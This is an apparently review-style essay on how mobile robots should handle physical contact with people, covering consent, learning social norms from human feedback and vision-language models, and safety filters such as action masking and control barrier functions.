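Morgenstein and his co-authors let training determine how a robot should handle contact. They gave a simulated robot two goals, to follow a rough path and to disturb people as little as possible. They measured disturbance as the contact force divided by the pain threshold of 130 N, so a brush of 13 N counts as 0.1 and a shove of 195 N as 1.5.

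The threshold only sets the scale of the penalty, so this is a soft constraint and not an upper limit on force. The researchers tested the planner in 360 simulated trials and counted a trial as a success if no contact exceeded 130 N, even if the robot found no safe path and stopped gently. The planner succeeded in 96% of trials below one person per square metre, 90% at that density, and 73% above it. Contact therefore exceeded 130 N in more than a quarter of trials in the densest crowds, where tolerating contact is most useful.

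Some of these failures had physical causes. The camera couldn't see people's feet and lower legs closer than 0.25 m. Sometimes the robot recognised a person and tried to reverse, but its motors couldn't reverse it in time. The paper describes planned tests in which people would press a clicker whenever they felt uncomfortable, but it contains no results from these tests.

A humanoid would need sensors in places that a front bumper like Qolo's doesn't cover. Lehmann et al. (2022), in *Hey, robot! An investigation of getting robot's attention through touch*, mention an earlier experiment in which Pepper, a humanoid 1.2 m tall, bumped, pushed and clamped people as it moved through a crowd. Of these contacts, 70% involved its arms and hands, where a front bumper would not detect them.

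### Touch that serves a purpose

A robot moving through a crowd touches people incidentally. Other robots touch people deliberately, and people's reactions then depend partly on the reason. Lehmann et al. summarise experiments by Chen and colleagues on robot touch in a nursing context. Participants responded more favourably when the robot touched them to clean their skin than when it did so to comfort them.

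A plausible explanation is that cleaning gives the touch a purpose the person can check, since they can see the cloth and know when the job is over. A comforting touch depends on the belief that someone cares, and people may find that hard to believe of a machine. The result still shouldn't become a general rule that useful touch is acceptable, because a touch may be useful only to the robot. Morgenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot arm deliberately touched people to get them to step out of its path. That touch had a practical purpose but didn't benefit the person being touched.

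Later studies had mixed results. According to Lehmann et al., Arnold and Scheutz showed people videos of a robot touching someone and found that touch improved their opinion of the robot's social performance. In another video study, viewers rated how pleasant it looked when a human hand, a small robot's hand, a mannequin's arm or a plastic tube stroked someone's hand. They didn't rate the robot significantly higher than the mannequin or the tube. Both studies relied on watching someone else being touched, which is a weak substitute for being touched.

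How a robot responds to being touched may also matter. Lehmann et al. asked 54 people to touch a humanoid's hand while it was looking away, and then to choose among four reactions. More preferred the robot to draw its hand back than to move it towards them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some participants explained that a defensive reaction suits a stranger, while moving closer would suit a friend. By that reasoning, a defensive reaction would suit a delivery robot, since almost everyone it meets is a stranger.

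Touching a robot can also change how people behave. Ren and Belpaeme (2024), in *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour*, had 38 people play a game in which they earned more by inflating a balloon further, but lost the money if it burst. Nao, a small humanoid robot, encouraged them to keep inflating, and in some rounds invited them to shake its hand, give it a high five or hold it on their lap. Touching the robot increased their risk-taking. Gentle touch also lowered their stress, but more intense contact did not. In a second experiment with 36 people, a plastic box replaced the robot, and touching the box had no such effect.

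In this experiment people touched the robot, so the result may not apply to robots that initiate touch. It is still a reason for caution about friendly contact in shops or amusement arcades, where the operator profits if visitors take more risks or spend more money. People in all these experiments had agreed to take part, so their reactions are poor evidence of how a stranger at a bus stop would feel about the same touch.

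### How consent changes the rule

Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) argue in *When Exceptions are the Norm* that robotics has neglected consent, the factor that separates these situations. They start from tort law, the part of civil law that deals with wrongs people do to one another. The same punch is a battery in the street but part of the sport in a boxing ring, because consent determines which norm applies.

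Consent to touch applies only to a particular act in a particular setting. For example, a restaurant guest may extend his arms so that the head waiter can take his coat. If the waiter patted him down instead, the guest would rightly object, although he might accept the same pat-down at an airport. A robot that records only that the guest consented misses which act he agreed to and in what setting.

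Sarathy and colleagues distinguish several kinds of consent recognised in common law.

| Kind of consent | When it exists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | The person is willing, and says so or shows it | The guest extends his arms to give up his coat |
| Apparent | The person is unwilling, but the other party reasonably believes otherwise | Someone shakes a business contact's hand before she can react, unaware that she objects to touch |
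| Presumed | The person hasn't agreed, but reasonably would have if asked | A passer-by pushes a child out of the way of a car and breaks his arm |
| Constructive | A reasonable person would agree, so the law overrides any objection | A police officer makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident |

They offer these categories as a guide for designers and do not claim that robots should have legal standing. The categories are easier to judge when applied to people a public robot might meet.

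A robot on a crowded platform can't ask bystanders for permission before every nudge. Sarathy and colleagues describe a man who bumps into someone in a busy restaurant, where custom makes it reasonable to assume that people accept such contact. But that custom applies to bumps between people and varies from place to place. It is unclear whether anyone expects to be nudged by a 45 kg machine, and Sarathy and colleagues ask whether people hold robots to a stricter standard. A bystander's silence doesn't establish consent either. In another of their examples, a taxi passenger says nothing while the driver takes a route she finds distressing, and someone squeezed against a robot may stay quiet for similar reasons. The bump in the restaurant was also an accident, whereas a manufacturer that programs a fleet to push through crowds decides to do so months in advance.

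Sarathy and colleagues explain that the law treats children as lacking the capacity to consent, so a five-year-old who runs up to a robot with open arms hasn't given valid consent to a hug. At a supervised event the operator could ask a parent, but on a pavement the robot would have to estimate the child's age and then work out which adult, if any, is responsible.

The case for presuming consent is strongest when someone is about to fall, since most people would rather have a bruised arm than a broken hip. The difficulty is recognising the fall. Suppose one encounter in 100,000 involves a real fall, and in one encounter in 1,000 the robot mistakes something else, such as a person bending to tie a shoelace, for a fall. Even if it recognises every real fall, it will grab about a hundred people who were fine for each one it helps, and may knock some of them over. The same error rate is far less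 serious for a walking-aid robot in a hospital. If its patients stumble on one walk in a hundred, it makes about ten correct grabs for every mistaken one, and the patients can agree beforehand to being grabbed.

The offered handshake is the easiest of these cases, because the person shows actual consent by holding out a hand. That consent covers only brief contact with that hand, and the person can withdraw it at any moment. Sarathy and colleagues describe a guest who holds a palm downwards over his wine glass to signal "not yet", and a robot could easily mistake a similar gesture for an offer. A cautious robot could hold its own hand still and let the person close the remaining distance, which would comply with the form of the ban that forbids the robot from initiating contact. The robot's hand must also be safe to hold, and Ren and Belpaeme warn that both Nao and Pepper have gaps that can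 trap fingers.

### Whether to allow exceptions at all

These ambiguities are one reason to keep a flat ban. An exception for willing people only works if the robot can tell who is willing and keeps checking that they still are. The humanoid that hugged a student in Xi'an held on until staff separated them. Whatever caused the hug, a robot with permission to hug people would need to notice immediately when someone wanted it to end.

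People can also exploit exceptions. An owner who wants to use a robot to harass someone could tell it that the person has asked for a hug, and then blame the software for misunderstanding. A flat ban removes that excuse, because the robot should have refused in any case. The balloon experiment suggests that a business might also have its own reasons to interpret consent loosely.

The errors also differ in severity. A robot that wrongly refuses a handshake causes brief awkwardness, while one that wrongly grabs a frail person may cause a fracture from which they never fully recover. If designers can't estimate how often a robot will wrongly grab someone, they have good reason to accept many wrongful refusals. This argument is strongest for handshakes and hugs, and weaker in a dense crowd, where stopping can also injure someone.

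Those who favour exceptions can reply that a narrow, written exception has clearer limits than a learned one. A robot trained on thousands of successful greetings might learn to touch people who seem friendly, and nobody could say where "friendly" ends. A written exception could instead allow a handshake only if the robot's base is stationary, its arm doesn't move towards the person, its grip force stays below a set value and its hand opens as soon as the person pulls. Testers can check each condition and try to make the robot violate it. A learned model could still judge whether someone seems to want a handshake, but the handshake would also have to meet the written conditions.

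Sarathy and colleagues suggest representing consent as explicit rules that link a cue to a permitted behaviour. They ask whether robots that presume consent should do so only for a few specially designed behaviours. They also want robots to be able to suppress even automatic movements when consent changes.

Written conditions can't establish that someone is willing to be touched, because they check the movement of a hand, and a person may reach out to push the robot away. They can limit the harm when the robot gets it wrong. A stationary handshake therefore seems defensible, but a hug doesn't, because it restricts the person's movement and makes a mistake harder to escape.

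For crowds, a comparable exception would permit light contact through a padded front at very low speed. Using the earlier figures, a 35 kg robot with 2 cm of padding would have to drive at about 0.2 m/s to keep the average impact force below 45 N. In a crowd walking at a normal pace, it would be almost as much of an obstacle as a stopped robot. The exception therefore makes sense mainly where the crowd is barely moving, such as at the doors of a full train.

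## How robots learn social norms from people

An engineer can calculate how gently a robot must push past passengers at the doors of a full train, but not whether the passengers will accept being pushed. That information has to come from people, who can show the robot what to do, say which of two behaviours they prefer, rate what it did or tell it a rule. In recent years developers have also used vision-language models, which are trained on text and images that people produced, to judge behaviour in place of people.

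### Demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the robot's job, usually by steering the robot with a remote control. *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of demonstrations called SCAND, in which people steered robots considerately through crowds on a university campus.

The simplest way to use such recordings is imitation learning, in which the software learns to give the command that the driver gave in similar circumstances, without estimating why. If drivers always slowed down beside a fountain because children play there, the robot may slow down at the fountain when nobody is around and speed past children elsewhere. The recordings also contain few examples of recovering from errors, since good drivers rarely make them.

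A robot that learns by imitation can miss the social part of a demonstration. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested ViNT, a general navigation model trained partly on SCAND, on a four-legged robot in four staged scenes. The robot often headed straight for its goal, even when that meant passing between people who were talking or taking photographs.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reasons for a driver's behaviour by looking for a reward that would make that behaviour the best choice. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, from a given reward to behaviour that scores well. An inferred reward carries over better to new places, because "stay away from people" still makes sense in a building with a different layout. But many rewards explain the same behaviour, as Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning Reward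 Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*. A driver who keeps to the right and passes everyone at a distance of 1 m might care about the distance, the side or avoiding damage to the robot. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, since it makes all behaviour equally good. The algorithm needs further assumptions to choose among these explanations.

Demonstrations give only a lower limit on how bad a driver considers contact. If a driver accepts a four-second detour to avoid brushing against someone, the driver must consider contact worse than a four-second delay. The driver would take the same detour whether contact seemed as bad as a five-second delay or a five-hour one, so the recording isn't enough to tell which.

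### Comparisons

People often find it easier to pick the better of two behaviours than to demonstrate a good one. A rater might watch two short videos of a robot passing a pedestrian and choose one. From many such choices, the software fits a reward model, a learned function that scores how acceptable a behaviour is to people. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

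where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two behaviours. Equal scores give 50%. If A's score is 1.1 higher, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, so the model predicts that 1/1.33, or 75%, of raters will prefer A. Training works in the opposite direction and adjusts the scores until the predicted percentages fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between the two videos' scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Comparisons therefore can't show where acceptable behaviour ends. If both videos show the robot hitting someone, the gentler collision still gets the higher score, unless the rater can answer "neither" and the developers have a way to use that answer.

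The formula also doesn't show which raters disagreed. A difference of 1.1 can arise when every rater leans slightly towards A, or when three quarters of them always choose A and the rest, who might all be wheelchair users, always choose B.

Some recent systems skip the separate reward model and train a vision-language model directly on pairs of answers. *E-SocialNav* (Xiao, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this with direct preference optimization, which uses the same S-shaped curve to make the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one. In one pair, the preferred answer is to stop and wait for a clear path, and the rejected one is to continue straight ahead. People wrote the preferred answers, but the researchers produced the rejected ones by altering facts in the preferred ones, so nobody compared the two. Pairs like these can teach a model to avoid plain mistakes, but they include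 few of the close calls on which people's preferences would be most informative.

### Ratings

A rating is a number for a single behaviour, such as −1 for cutting someone off or 4 out of 5 for a smooth pass. Unlike a comparison, it can mark a behaviour as bad in itself. But raters use scales differently, and a single number for a ten-second encounter doesn't show whether the speed, the distance or a late swerve lowered it.

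Ratings also depend on what the rater has come to expect. Hsiung and colleagues describe two algorithms that interpret ratings differently. TAMER treats a rating as a delayed estimate of how good the action was. COACH allows for teachers who judge an action against the robot's current behaviour, and so praise a clumsy robot for something they would not praise in a skilled one. Software designed for the wrong kind of teacher may lower its estimate of an action when the teacher has merely got used to it.

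To study such mismatches, Hsiung and colleagues simulated a robot on a grid of 50 coloured cells. It had to reach a goal and learn which colours were off limits from feedback given by teacher programs. One teacher scored the long-term consequences of the robot's behaviour, but the robot treated each score as a rating of its latest move. Robots that gave weight to distant rewards then reached the goal but broke many prohibitions, while those that gave them little weight broke few prohibitions but rarely reached the goal. When the teacher instead compared only the latest move with ideal behaviour, robots that gave weight to distant rewards learned to reach the goal with few violations.

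### Instructions

Instructions are a natural source of prohibitions because they can cover things that have never happened. For example, a nurse can tell a robot to stay out of the treatment room before it has tried to go in.

People are worse at listing prohibitions than prescriptions. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) showed 80 people pictures of scenes such as a library or a restaurant and asked them to type what one is supposed to do there, or what one is not allowed to do. People listed about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene. In a second experiment, they also recognised prohibitions more slowly and less reliably. However, prohibitions carried over better from place to place. Among the ten most common answers for each of eight scenes, 37 of the 80 prohibitions appeared in only one scene, compared with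 70 of the 80 prescriptions. A hand-written list of prohibitions may therefore be useful in more places than a list of prescriptions, but a list written in one sitting may be incomplete.

An early system from Yale University, described in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019), learned norms about property from both rules and examples. It stored them as readable rules such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any". When a person forbade an action on one object, the software looked for a general rule that covered the case, adding conditions to exclude objects the person had allowed. It narrowed spoken rules in a similar way, on the assumption that people leave conditions out. For example, someone who says "don't touch my stuff" may mean only while they are using it.

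In simulations with 20 blocks and three owners, the learned rules were 99.5% accurate when the teacher had given permissions for every block and the robot knew who owned what. Accuracy fell to 76% when the teacher had given permissions for only a quarter of the blocks and ownership was uncertain. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have been 58% accurate. In a task where the robot had to throw away every block that the rules allowed, it made an average of 6.3 mistakes while learning, compared with 15 for a robot that learned nothing. That many mistakes is acceptable when a robot is learning rules about blocks, but not when it is learning a ban on physical contact.

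Tan and colleagues also tried the system on Baxter, a two-armed robot. When it was about to throw away a red object, its user said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot then left that user's other red objects alone. When a second person asked it to throw one of the first user's objects away, it refused. But when that person claimed to be the object's only owner and repeated the request, the robot obeyed. Accepting such claims without checking them would be a serious weakness in a robot that takes instructions from anyone in the street.

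### Teachers who switch methods

In 2022 and 2023, researchers at Brown University studied how people teach robots when they can choose the method. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting, either by telling it what to do or by evaluating the action it proposed. Most participants (89.5%) used both methods, switching between them in response to the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and its apparent progress. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) had already found that the choice depends on how expert the robot seems and how well it is learning. In *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, Chi and Malle (2023) report that the teacher's growing trust in the robot also influences the choice.

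Algorithms designed for one kind of feedback handle this behaviour poorly, because they discard the information conveyed when a teacher changes method in response to the robot's apparent improvement. Hsiung and colleagues therefore built an algorithm that accepts both instructions and evaluations. On their grid, a mixture of 70% instructions and 30% evaluations gave the best compromise, since more instruction tended to reduce violations and more evaluation tended to help the robot reach its goal. In the 2022 norm-learning paper, letting teachers say which rooms were acceptable, instead of commenting on each step, made learning faster.

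The algorithms learned on a grid from programmed teachers, and the human participants taught an on-screen robot that they never had to move around in a real public space. Direct teaching may also become less common. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, expect people to move from teaching robots to supervising them and correcting their mistakes. For a public robot, the supervisor would usually be one of the operator's employees.

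### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model learns social norms from captions, stories and advice, mostly written by people who never dealt with a robot. It can then answer questions about new scenes, so a developer can ask it which of several paths is the most polite without collecting any ratings, or give it a written list of rules to apply. But it can't infer how strongly the people in front of the robot hold a norm.

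Fang and colleagues use such a model to choose among routes. A conventional planner first finds three to six routes that avoid obstacles and people's predicted positions. The software draws these routes on the camera image, and the model picks the one that best fits social conventions. A separate, faster controller steers the robot around people, so a late answer from the model shouldn't by itself cause a collision.

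The researchers tested the robot in four scenes: one person on a ladder wiping a glass wall, two people chatting as they walked, two taking photographs, and several queuing at a vending machine. The robot stayed out of the zones the researchers had defined around these activities, and did better overall than the five other methods they tested. The evidence is thin, however, with three trials per scene. The researchers told participants where to stand or walk, and also decided what counted as good behaviour. They counted a violation of personal space only when the robot came within 0.25 m of someone, half the threshold others often use.

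Part of this success is due to the planner. In a separate test on ten scenes, before the vision-language model made any choice, 39% of the paths the planner sampled cut through a group of people when it ignored where they were heading. This fell to 9% when the planner predicted their movements 2.4 seconds ahead.

Because the model receives only the current image, it can miss a queue that extends beyond the frame. It can also rank norms incorrectly when several activities happen at once. The planner may also discard the best path before the model evaluates it.

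Munje and colleagues tested whether vision-language models understand such scenes. They took 60 short scenes from SCAND, averaging six or seven people each, and prepared 4,968 multiple-choice questions about where people were, how they moved and how they interacted with the robot. At least five people recruited online answered the questions for each scene. Each score below is the probability that an answer matches a randomly chosen participant's.

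| Source of the answers | All questions | Positions | Movement | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 74% | 71% | 73% | 76% |
| Hand-written rules using tracked positions | 64% | 57% | 62% | 71% |
| o4-mini | 62% | 54% | 59% | 66% |
| Average participant | 60% | 56% | 59% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 58% | 55% | 46% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 56% | 51% | 47% |

People disagreed so often that the most common answer matched only 74% of their answers. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, did slightly better than the average participant and slightly worse than the hand-written rules. Models also failed on many questions that people answered almost unanimously, especially in dense crowds. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well have closed the gap.

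Choosing an action is also difficult. Xiao and colleagues tested models on 60 held-out images from SNEI, a dataset of 325 images that people had annotated with what the robot should do. Their own small model named the exact annotated action for 33 images, GPT-4o for 27 and Claude for 25. With so few images, each score has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the ranking is uncertain.

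The wording of the request can matter as much as the choice of model. In Xiao and Yamasaki's *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o got 33 of 60 SNEI images right without any special instructions. It got 38 right when told to explain its reasoning and "perform competitively against humans", and 30 when given only a description of its job. A small model trained on the dataset dropped from 27 to 16 when told to compete with humans. Some of these differences could be chance, but that is less likely for the last one. An instruction to compete contains no information about manners or the scene, so it shouldn't change which action is polite.

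Requiring a model's action to match the human annotation exactly can count acceptable actions as errors. For one image, the model from Xiao and colleagues recommended stopping, while the annotation was to turn left slowly. They attribute this to a cautious bias common among human annotators. A robot that learns the same caution may stop too readily in a moving crowd.

Large models can also be too slow. *SocialNav-MoE* (2025) measured GPT-4o at 0.21 answers per second on SNEI, or one every 4.7 seconds. In the earlier example, the delivery robot and the woman walking towards it would have met before the first answer arrived. The paper's smaller model gave 1.7 answers per second, which is fast enough to choose a route but not to react to someone who suddenly steps sideways.

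### Faults that the methods share

The people who give feedback on a robot's behavior are seldom the ones who have to get out of its way. Munje and colleagues had online participants judge 2.5-second clips but did not ask the pedestrians in them. Fang and colleagues trained their model on images in which GPT-4o, rather than a person, chose the correct paths. If an operator collects ratings from customers, who want fast delivery, they may approve of a robot that pedestrians find pushy. Wider data collection helps only partly, because pooling recordings from several countries, such as those Marpally and colleagues gathered, can mix contradictory local customs.

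Dangerous situations are also rare in the data. Suppose that one image in 10,000 shows a child running out from behind a parked van. A random sample of 4,851 images, the size of Fang and colleagues' training set, would have a 38% chance of including at least one such image. For the 265 training images that Xiao and colleagues used, the chance would be below 3%. Developers can add simulated cases, but only of dangers they have thought of.

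What people do also differs from what they approve of. Demonstrations mainly provide evidence of behaviour, while ratings mainly provide evidence of approval. Pedestrians cross against the light when no car is coming and squeeze past others when they are late, yet many would object if a robot did the same. Ratings can set too high a standard, because people may praise a courtesy that hardly anyone practises, such as waiting until a pavement is completely clear. Malle and colleagues add that a single reward function doesn't separate a community's norms from individuals' preferences.

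Finally, training fits a robot to a measurable stand-in for the norm, and the robot can score well on it while behaving badly. According to *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), the SEAN 2.0 simulator measures path efficiency, time spent not moving, completed tasks and collision rate. A robot could do well on all four and still repeatedly cut in front of people. In Fang and colleagues' tests, a robot using an older method, VLM-Social-Nav, got a perfect score on one measure in the scene with two people chatting as they walked, because it spent no time in the zone between them. But it had stopped and turned on the spot in front of a pedestrian, blocking the way.

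### Why a learned penalty on contact is not a prohibition

Suppose a developer shows raters pairs of videos that differ only in whether the robot brushes against someone, and 99% prefer the video without contact. The comparison formula then gives a score difference of ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6. In other pairs, one robot arrives a second earlier, and 60% prefer the faster one, a difference of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the reward model adds these scores, contact lowers the total as much as a delay of about 11 seconds, so a planner that maximises the total will brush against someone whenever that saves at least 12 seconds.

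Planners usually weight the penalty for contact by its probability, which lowers it further. A 10% risk of contact counts as a tenth of the penalty, or 0.46, so the robot would take that risk to save 1.2 seconds. None of the raters approved this choice, and none of the videos showed it.

Stronger agreement among raters raises the penalty for contact, but a large enough time saving can still outweigh it. If 99.9% prefer no contact, the penalty rises to 6.9, or about 17 seconds. If the raters are unanimous, the formula has no finite best fit, and the penalty keeps growing for as long as training continues. Its final size then depends on when the developer stops training, or on settings that keep scores small, and is a poor measure of how wrong people think contact is.

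The developer could override the data and set the penalty to a million. But then a one-in-10,000 risk of contact would carry an expected penalty of 100 points, the same as a four-minute delay, and the robot would hardly move on a busy pavement. It would still make contact if the reward were large enough, even if the model had assigned that reward to an unfamiliar scene by mistake.

A robot that has learned explicit rules can still break them when it is uncertain whether they apply. Tan and colleagues built a robot that calculated the probability that a rule applied and obeyed the rule only if that probability was above a threshold set by the user. If it calculated a 75% probability that a wallet belonged to someone and the threshold was 80%, it would throw the wallet away.

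A learned penalty can also become too weak to prevent contact, even if raters object to contact as much as before. If the next group of raters is more impatient and 80% prefer the faster robot, each second saved becomes worth 1.39 points. The penalty for contact is still 4.6, but the robot will now touch someone to save four seconds. Changes in the ratings would not affect a limit in the safety filter.

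## Enforcing fixed limits on a learned planner

Engineers can build a ban on contact into a safety filter, the reward, the training procedure or the set of actions from which the planner chooses. Where they put it determines whether "do not drive into a person" is a prohibition, a limit that must hold only on average, or one preference among several.

| Where the rule acts | What it guarantees | Under which assumptions | Main cost |
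|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Nothing formal; contact becomes less likely | The street resembles the training scenes | Tuning, and a timid robot if the penalty is too high |
| Constrained training | At best, an average below a set limit | Training has met the limit, and the street resembles the training scenes | Some speed, without protection in any single encounter |
| Removal of forbidden actions before the planner chooses | The planner can't choose a forbidden action | Perception and the model of how everyone moves are right, and a permitted action remains | More trips that run out of time |
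| Correction of the chosen action | No forbidden action reaches the motors | The same | Interrupted motion, and a planner that may come to depend on the correction |

### Penalties and averages

A penalty is the easiest of the four to add. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot with a reward of +1 for reaching its goal, −0.5 for hitting a person and −0.05 for hitting an obstacle, plus smaller terms for progress, smooth turning and distance from people. Suppose this robot can either wait until its time runs out, which earns nothing, or push through a gap where it has a probability p of hitting someone and ending the run. Without the smaller terms, pushing through earns (1 − p) − 0.5p = 1 − 1.5p on average, which is more than waiting earns whenever p is below two thirds.

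The trained robots did far better than that, hitting people in at most 0.3% of simulated runs. This was probably because going around people or waiting a moment usually worked too. The simulated pedestrians could also see the robot and avoid it.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) classifies penalties as soft constraints without formal guarantees. Penalties remain popular because they need no model of how the robot and its surroundings move. The robot learns what is unsafe from experience, in this case by hitting people, so developers do most of this training in simulation.

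Constrained training replaces the fixed penalty with a limit. The software tracks a measure of unwanted behavior, such as the number of times the robot comes too close to someone, and looks for the policy with the highest reward that keeps the average of this measure below the limit. A common method still uses a penalty, but raises it while the average is too high and lowers it once the average is below the limit. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026) applies this to a robot that follows one person through a crowd, with separate limits for intrusions on pedestrians, intrusions on obstacles and the following distance. An engineer can interpret a limit on intrusions per trip more easily than a penalty's weight in the reward.

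As Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) point out in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, such training limits the expected total cost but doesn't make the robot safe at each moment. A limit of one contact per 100 trips permits a robot that makes 99 trips without contact and knocks someone over on the hundredth. It also permits a robot that touches someone on every tenth trip through a street market, if only a tenth of its trips go there and the others involve no contact.

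### Removing forbidden actions before the planner chooses

At each step, software works out which actions are provably safe and lets the planner choose only from those. Krasowski and colleagues call this method action masking.

Van Der Meer and colleagues restrict the commands available to a wheeled robot with a learned planner. The robot's possible combinations of forward speed and turning rate form a triangle, and the software shrinks this triangle according to the latest laser scan so that the robot's next position doesn't overlap with anything the scanner has measured. They describe this as protection against static obstacles. Around moving people, the robot still depends on what it learned from the reward.

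The researchers compared a simple learned planner with and without this step. The step reduced collisions with obstacles from 12.6% of simulated runs to 1.5%, but increased timeouts from 0.9% to 5.4%. Overall, the robot reached its goal in 92.9% of runs, up from 86.3%. The method can still allow collisions because it removes only the actions that look forbidden in the sensor data, to which the simulator had added noise.

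*Safe Gap-based Planning in Dynamic Settings* (Asselmeier, Zaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that removes whole routes instead of single commands. The planner looks for gaps between obstacles, predicts how each gap will move, and discards those the robot couldn't get through in time. The paper proves that the remaining routes are collision-free under ideal conditions. In 10,000 simulated trials with one randomly generated gap each, the robot got through 6,987 times and never collided. In 2,668 of the other trials, passing would have required the robot to exceed its speed limit, and in 345 the gap closed first.

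The robot therefore failed to get through in 30% of the trials. The percentage means little because random gaps are a poor model of a pavement, but a guarantee of this kind always allows the robot to stay where it is. The researchers also keep a filter after the planner as a last resort, because real robots don't meet the ideal conditions. For example, they can't change speed instantly.

### Correcting the action afterwards

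A filter after the planner can replace a forbidden action with a prepared one, such as braking, or project it, which means changing it to the nearest permitted action. If the planner commands 1.2 m/s where the limit is 0.7 m/s, replacement might stop the robot, while projection would slow it to 0.7 m/s.

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone. They used five learning algorithms, with ten random starts for each. None of the three methods violated the safety limits, while the unprotected algorithms kept violating them even after training had settled. On the drone task, replacement earned the highest reward on average and intervened less than projection.

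The result may not apply on pavements, where a robot that brakes fully whenever it slightly exceeds a limit would annoy the people behind it. It seems more useful that performance improved further when the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward each time the filter intervened. The penalty taught the planner to stay away from the limit, while the filter still guaranteed that the limit held.

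The guarantee for all three methods holds only if the model covers everything the real robot and its surroundings might do, and the robot starts in a state from which a safe course exists. Nobody can list everything a pedestrian might do, so designers often settle for a weaker guarantee such as passive safety.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

Many filters of the projecting kind use a control barrier function, which turns a minimum clearance into a speed limit that tightens as the robot gets closer. If d is the clearance, m the minimum and v the speed at which the robot approaches someone standing still, the rule is

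v ≤ α(d − m)

The constant α sets how fast the robot may use up the remaining distance, d − m. With α = 1 per second, d = 1.2 m and m = 0.5 m, the closing speed is limited to 0.7 m/s, so the filter reduces a command of 1.2 m/s towards a stationary person to 0.7 m/s. If the person is walking towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, their combined speed must not exceed 0.7 m/s, so the robot can approach at no more than 0.2 m/s.

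Suppose the person stands still and the robot drives toward them as fast as the rule allows. The distance above the minimum shrinks from 0.7 m to 0.26 m after one second and to 0.09 m after two, but it never reaches zero, because the speed limit shrinks with it. The general form of the rule replaces d − m with any function h that is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter then prevents h from falling faster than αh.

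A larger α lets the robot slow down later but requires stronger brakes. With α = 1 per second, a robot travelling at 1.2 m/s starts to slow down 1.7 m from the person, and its deceleration never exceeds 1.2 m/s². With α = 4 per second, it keeps its speed until it is 0.8 m away and then has to brake at 4.8 m/s². The delivery robot in the earlier stopping-distance example could brake at only 2 m/s², so it would stop too late to keep the minimum distance.

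In two dimensions, the filter limits only the part of the velocity that points towards the person. A robot moving at 1.2 m/s at an angle of 60° to the line between them approaches at 0.6 m/s, which is within the limit, so the filter passes the command unchanged. Each nearby person adds one inequality limiting the robot's approach speed, and the filter computes the velocity closest to the planner's command that satisfies them all.

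A safety filter works even behind a planner that takes no account of people. In one test in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026), the planner only commanded 0.75 m/s straight ahead. In a library, the filter steered the robot away from a static obstacle and made it slow down and wait while someone crossed in front. *CN-CBF* (2026) pairs a planner that has no perception and runs 20 times a second with a filter that runs 250 times a second. In its simulations, pedestrians don't avoid the robot.

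The simple formula assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, which real robots can't. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) therefore uses a barrier that includes the robot's current speed and an acceleration limit, but it also assumes more about how pedestrians move. Filters also compute their corrections only at intervals. *Can I join you?* (2026) uses a filter for groups of humanoids that treats a robot steered by a person as stationary until the next update. If a filter treated a pedestrian walking at 1.3 m/s the same way and updated every 0.1 s, the pedestrian's assumed position would be off by 13 cm by the next update. The paper accordingly calls its filter "a safety intervention rather than a guarantee of collision-free behavior".

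### Learned manners and a final check in SoGuDiff

*SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned planner with a correction step and lets the operator adjust the robot's social behaviour through four numbers between −1 and +1. These control how much distance the robot keeps from people, on which side it passes them, how readily it yields and how carefully it avoids splitting groups. Such settings could also adapt a robot to local custom.

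The planner is a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a path remains. It produces five candidate paths, each covering the next 1.6 seconds. To apply a style, the software compares the network's output with and without that style and exaggerates the difference. It then selects one path using a simple score for progress, smoothness and collisions.

The model learned these manners by imitating demonstrations that Schaible and colleagues generated with another planner. That planner minimised a hand-written social cost based on published research about personal space and walking, so the model mostly reproduces its designers' idea of good manners. Human recordings could replace the generated demonstrations if somebody labelled them by style.

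The projection step turns the selected path into one that the robot can drive. An optimiser keeps the new path as close to the selected one as it can within the limits on speed and acceleration. It is also meant to keep the centres of the robot and each pedestrian at least 0.65 m apart, which allows for a radius of 0.25 m each and a clearance of 0.15 m.

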